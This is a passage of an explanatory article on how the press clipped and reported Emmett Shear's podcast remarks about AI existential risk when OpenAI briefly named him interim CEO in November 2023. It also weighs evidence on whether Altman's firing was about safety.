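By 2025, his proposed remedy had shifted from the pace of AI development to the kind of AI that people build. In Complex Systems' *AI alignment, with Emmett Shear*, recorded in July 2025, he said he would accept a legal cap on the power of AI tools and a ban on building centralised control into them. He said this would buy "some time", but he thought the rest of the problem was almost entirely engineering. By November he was calling the idea of not building such AI at all "totally unrealistic and silly", and he associated that idea with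 campaigners for a pause. Unlike in the summer of 2023, he now had a company whose approach he was recommending, although he also said his reaction would be "thank God" if somebody else solved the problem first.

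## How did clips of the interviews spread, and did they represent him fairly?

Shear helped to spread the Bartlett interview by sharing part of it on X as a fair summary of his beliefs. BGR quotes the post but gives no date. Henshall links to a post by Shear from 16 June 2023, the day the episode came out, as an example of his public comments on existential risk. (The date comes from the post's number in the link, which encodes the time of posting.) The two are probably the same post. If so, Shear endorsed an excerpt five months before anyone had a reason to use it against him, though his endorsement doesn't cover the excerpts other people chose later.

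OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November and named Shear interim chief executive on 19 November. On 21 November the board and Altman reached a deal to reinstate him.

The second wave began within hours of the appointment. At 9:31 pm California time on 19 November (20 November UTC), the AI newsletter writer Rowan Cheung posted an excerpt of a podcast interview with Shear on X. Shear published his own statement about the job about three and a half hours later. Until then, people who wanted to know what the new chief executive thought about AI had an old podcast but nothing about his plans. Wikipedia's article on Shear still cites Cheung's post for Shear's p(doom), along with a Washington Post report of 20 November and the full episode.

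Most of the press coverage followed over the next two days. None of the reports discussed here gives the number of people who watched the clip. Reporters also went through Shear's old posts on X and often presented the podcast remarks alongside them. The South China Morning Post's version of Bloomberg's story includes the "universe-destroying bomb" in its summary, but the article is mostly about his old posts. In one, he said every paycheque from his internship at Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest backer, felt like payment for a little chunk of his soul.

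Some details changed as outlets copied one another. The Tatva's *Emmett Shear who once called 'AI' a universe destroying bomb* describes Shear as "confessing" the bomb comparison to the Wall Street Journal, although he made it on Bartlett's podcast.

### What did the reports keep?

Eight articles from that week show what reached readers. Six quote or paraphrase the Bartlett interview: those by BGR, Zahn, NDTV and AIPressRoom (reposting Futurism), Gizmodo's *Former OpenAI CEO*, and 404 Media's *New OpenAI CEO Was a Character in a Harry Potter Fanfic*. Axios' *Who is Emmett Shear, OpenAI's new interim CEO after Altman's ouster* (2023) gives his probability without naming the interview, and VICE's *'I'm a Doomer'* relies on his posts. In the table, a point counts as kept if it appears anywhere in the article.

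| Article | 5–50% range | Crude phrase | Bomb comparison | Less certain than Yudkowsky | Optimistic about other technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 404 Media | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| AIPressRoom | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Axios | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| BGR | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Gizmodo | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| NDTV | As 2–50% | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| VICE | No | No | No | No | Yes |
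| Zahn | Yes | No | No | No | No |

Shear made two main qualifications: he was less sure of doom than Yudkowsky, and he was enthusiastic about nearly every other technology. Each appears in two articles, but no article includes both. 404 Media reported only the first, and VICE only the second.

Reporters mostly handled Shear's probability range well. 404 Media printed the fullest version, in which Shear calls the range his "bid-ask spread" and says it is wide "because I have a lot of uncertainty". So he was already using the trading comparison in June, six months before he explained it to Mercury. The article's subheading describes the range as a belief in a "5-50 percent chance of AI-induced apocalypse". That is a reasonable paraphrase, since Shear himself defined p(doom) as "my probability of doom", but it leaves out his stated uncertainty.

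Axios was less accurate, reporting a 5 to 50 percent chance that AI "becomes an existential risk for humanity". That describes the chance of a risk, but Shear already thought AI posed one, and his range was for the catastrophe actually happening.

BGR's headline is the least accurate of the group. It quotes Shear as saying AI is so dangerous that "it should cause you to" panic, though he used a cruder phrase for panicking. In BGR's own article, the quotation begins with "That" rather than "it" and refers to Christiano's estimates. By changing that word, the headline turned a remark about researchers' opinions into one about the technology. AIPressRoom kept the order of the conversation, so its readers could see what Shear was answering.

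The headline misquotes Shear but doesn't misrepresent his view very much. He thought the experts' estimates should terrify people, so he presumably found the risk itself terrifying too, and the top of his own range was as high as the top of the one Bartlett had quoted to him. But in his actual remark he gave a reason for alarm, which was that informed people put the risk so high, and the headline omits that reason.

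Shear meant the word "universe" in his bomb remark almost literally, though out of context he sounds carried away. Gizmodo printed the sentences that came before it, in which he said the danger was more than human extinction. He called it "the potential destruction of all value in the light cone" and extended it to "any species caught in the wake of the explosion". The light cone here is the part of the universe that anything leaving Earth could ever reach, given that nothing travels faster than light.

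The same idea explains a post that Gizmodo and AIPressRoom both mentioned, in which he said he would rather have "the actual literal Nazis" rule the world forever than "flip a coin on the end of all value". He was comparing two terrible outcomes, one of which would end everything for everyone. The post is still a startling thing for a chief executive to have written, and reporters were entitled to mention it.

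The bomb quotation fairly represents how bad Shear thought the worst case was, but The Tatva's headline uses it less fairly, as a description of "AI". In November 2023 most readers would have taken "AI" to mean ChatGPT, not the future system Shear had in mind. The short versions left out that distinction, which probably misled people more than any other omission.

VICE's headline quotes "I'm a Doomer" from a sentence in which he goes on to say he favours going as fast as possible on everything except human-level AI. The article prints the whole sentence, along with a July post in which he calls himself "a techno-optimist who ALSO believes" that such an AI might be catastrophically dangerous. It also quotes him from April, when he mocked e/acc, a pro-technology movement, as "the movement that rejects reality".

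Shear did call himself a doomer, and VICE was right to report it, but the word meant different things to different people. On 18 November, the day before his appointment, he posted a chart in which a doomer is someone who wants to "slow down capabilities research", meaning work that makes AI systems more powerful. The second half of VICE's headline, which says that he wants to slow AI progress down, fits this definition. A person could hold that policy position while thinking disaster unlikely. BGR told its readers that a doomer is "convinced" that AI will put huge numbers of people out of work, and that it might also bring on a dystopia that hastens the end of humanity. That description doesn't fit Shear well, because his argument was about losing control of AI and had little to do with jobs.

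404 Media reported that Shear's name appears in *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a 660,000-word fan fiction that Yudkowsky wrote between 2010 and 2015 to interest people in rational thinking. The character with his name is a Gryffindor Quidditch player who falls off a possibly faulty broomstick. Shear had said that the cameo was a birthday gift, that he read the instalments as they came out, and that he reread the book in 2022.

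This is decent evidence that he had known Yudkowsky's ideas for years, but weak evidence of how far he agreed with them. The article concludes that he "agrees with Yudkowsky's arguments about AI", which is what he told Bartlett. But the quotation just above that conclusion also shows that he was much less sure of doom than Yudkowsky. AIPressRoom notes that he doesn't accept Yudkowsky's view "wholesale".

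By contrast, Cirstea found Shear's views "surprisingly nuanced", including in comparison with Altman's, in a LessWrong post of 20 November. Its links led to the whole discussion of AI rather than a short clip. But the post is one reader's impression, stated in a single sentence without reasons, and it drew no comments. It also appeared on a forum that Yudkowsky founded, where a range of 5 to 50 percent looks moderate. Most people who saw the clip would not have judged Shear by that forum's standards.

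### Did his appointment mean that the board had acted over safety?

Many people thought Altman was fired over the pace of AI development, and they had reason to. Axios attributed his dismissal to a "culture clash" over that pace and reported that several board members were deeply worried about advanced AI. According to VICE, the investor Marc Andreessen spent the weekend sharing posts that treated the firing as a victory for "doomers" and "decels" (people who want to slow AI down) over e/acc, or effective accelerationism. This explanation was circulating before most people knew who the new chief executive would be. When the board then picked Shear, a self-described doomer, Cheung's clip seemed to confirm it. 404 Media wrote that, seen this way, the choice "makes sense", and Gizmodo called Shear "undoubtedly chosen" for his views.

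Shear denied the first part of this in his statement on taking the job. He wrote that "the board did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety" and that its reasoning was "completely different". He also said he wasn't "crazy enough" to take the job without the board's support for selling OpenAI's models.

His denial deserves some weight, but not much. Zahn reports that the offer had reached him only hours before, so he was passing on what the directors had told him. In the same statement he promised to hire an independent investigator to look into the dismissal. Gizmodo, citing Bloomberg, reports that he later threatened to quit if the board didn't tell him why it had fired Altman, which suggests he didn't already know. He also had a reason to calm things down, because more than 500 employees were threatening to leave. His narrow wording, "any specific disagreement", also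 leaves room for a more general distrust.

Later evidence supports him better than his own position did. Helen Toner, one of the directors who fired Altman, wrote after stepping down that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company. Fortune (2023) quotes her: "we were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work". She had an interest in how people saw the decision, but Mira Murati, who was OpenAI's chief technology officer when Altman was fired, described a similar problem under oath in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports her concern that Altman said one thing to one person and "completely the opposite" to another.

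Safety did play a part, however. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* reports that Murati's testimony also raised concerns about Altman's safety record. She claimed he had said that GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced that November, didn't need a review by the company's deployment safety board. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. If a board can't trust what its chief executive tells it about safety, it has a safety problem as well as a trust problem, even if it doesn't want to slow anything down. This evidence doesn't fit well with Andreessen's account of a coup by people who wanted to stop AI, though Shear's "completely different" goes a little too far the other way.

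There is little public evidence about why the board chose Shear. The directors could have fired Altman for dishonesty and still liked the fact that his replacement took catastrophe seriously. Gizmodo gives no evidence for "undoubtedly", and its own article weakens the claim by reporting that Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub, and Alex Wang of Scale AI had turned the job down first. After two chaotic deadlines, the board may simply have wanted an experienced chief executive who would say yes. Murati described Shear to Altman in a text message as "rando Twitch guy" rather than as a doomer.

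Shear also did not use the job to slow OpenAI down, though readers of the headlines might have expected him to. His plan for the first 30 days was to have the investigation done, talk with staff, investors and customers, and reform the management team. Altman's return ended Shear's time in the job after about three days, and Shear wrote that he was "deeply pleased". *Emmett Shear lasted just 72 hours as Sam Altman's replacement* (Taylor, 2023) quotes him as calling this outcome the path that "maximized safety alongside doing right by all stakeholders involved".
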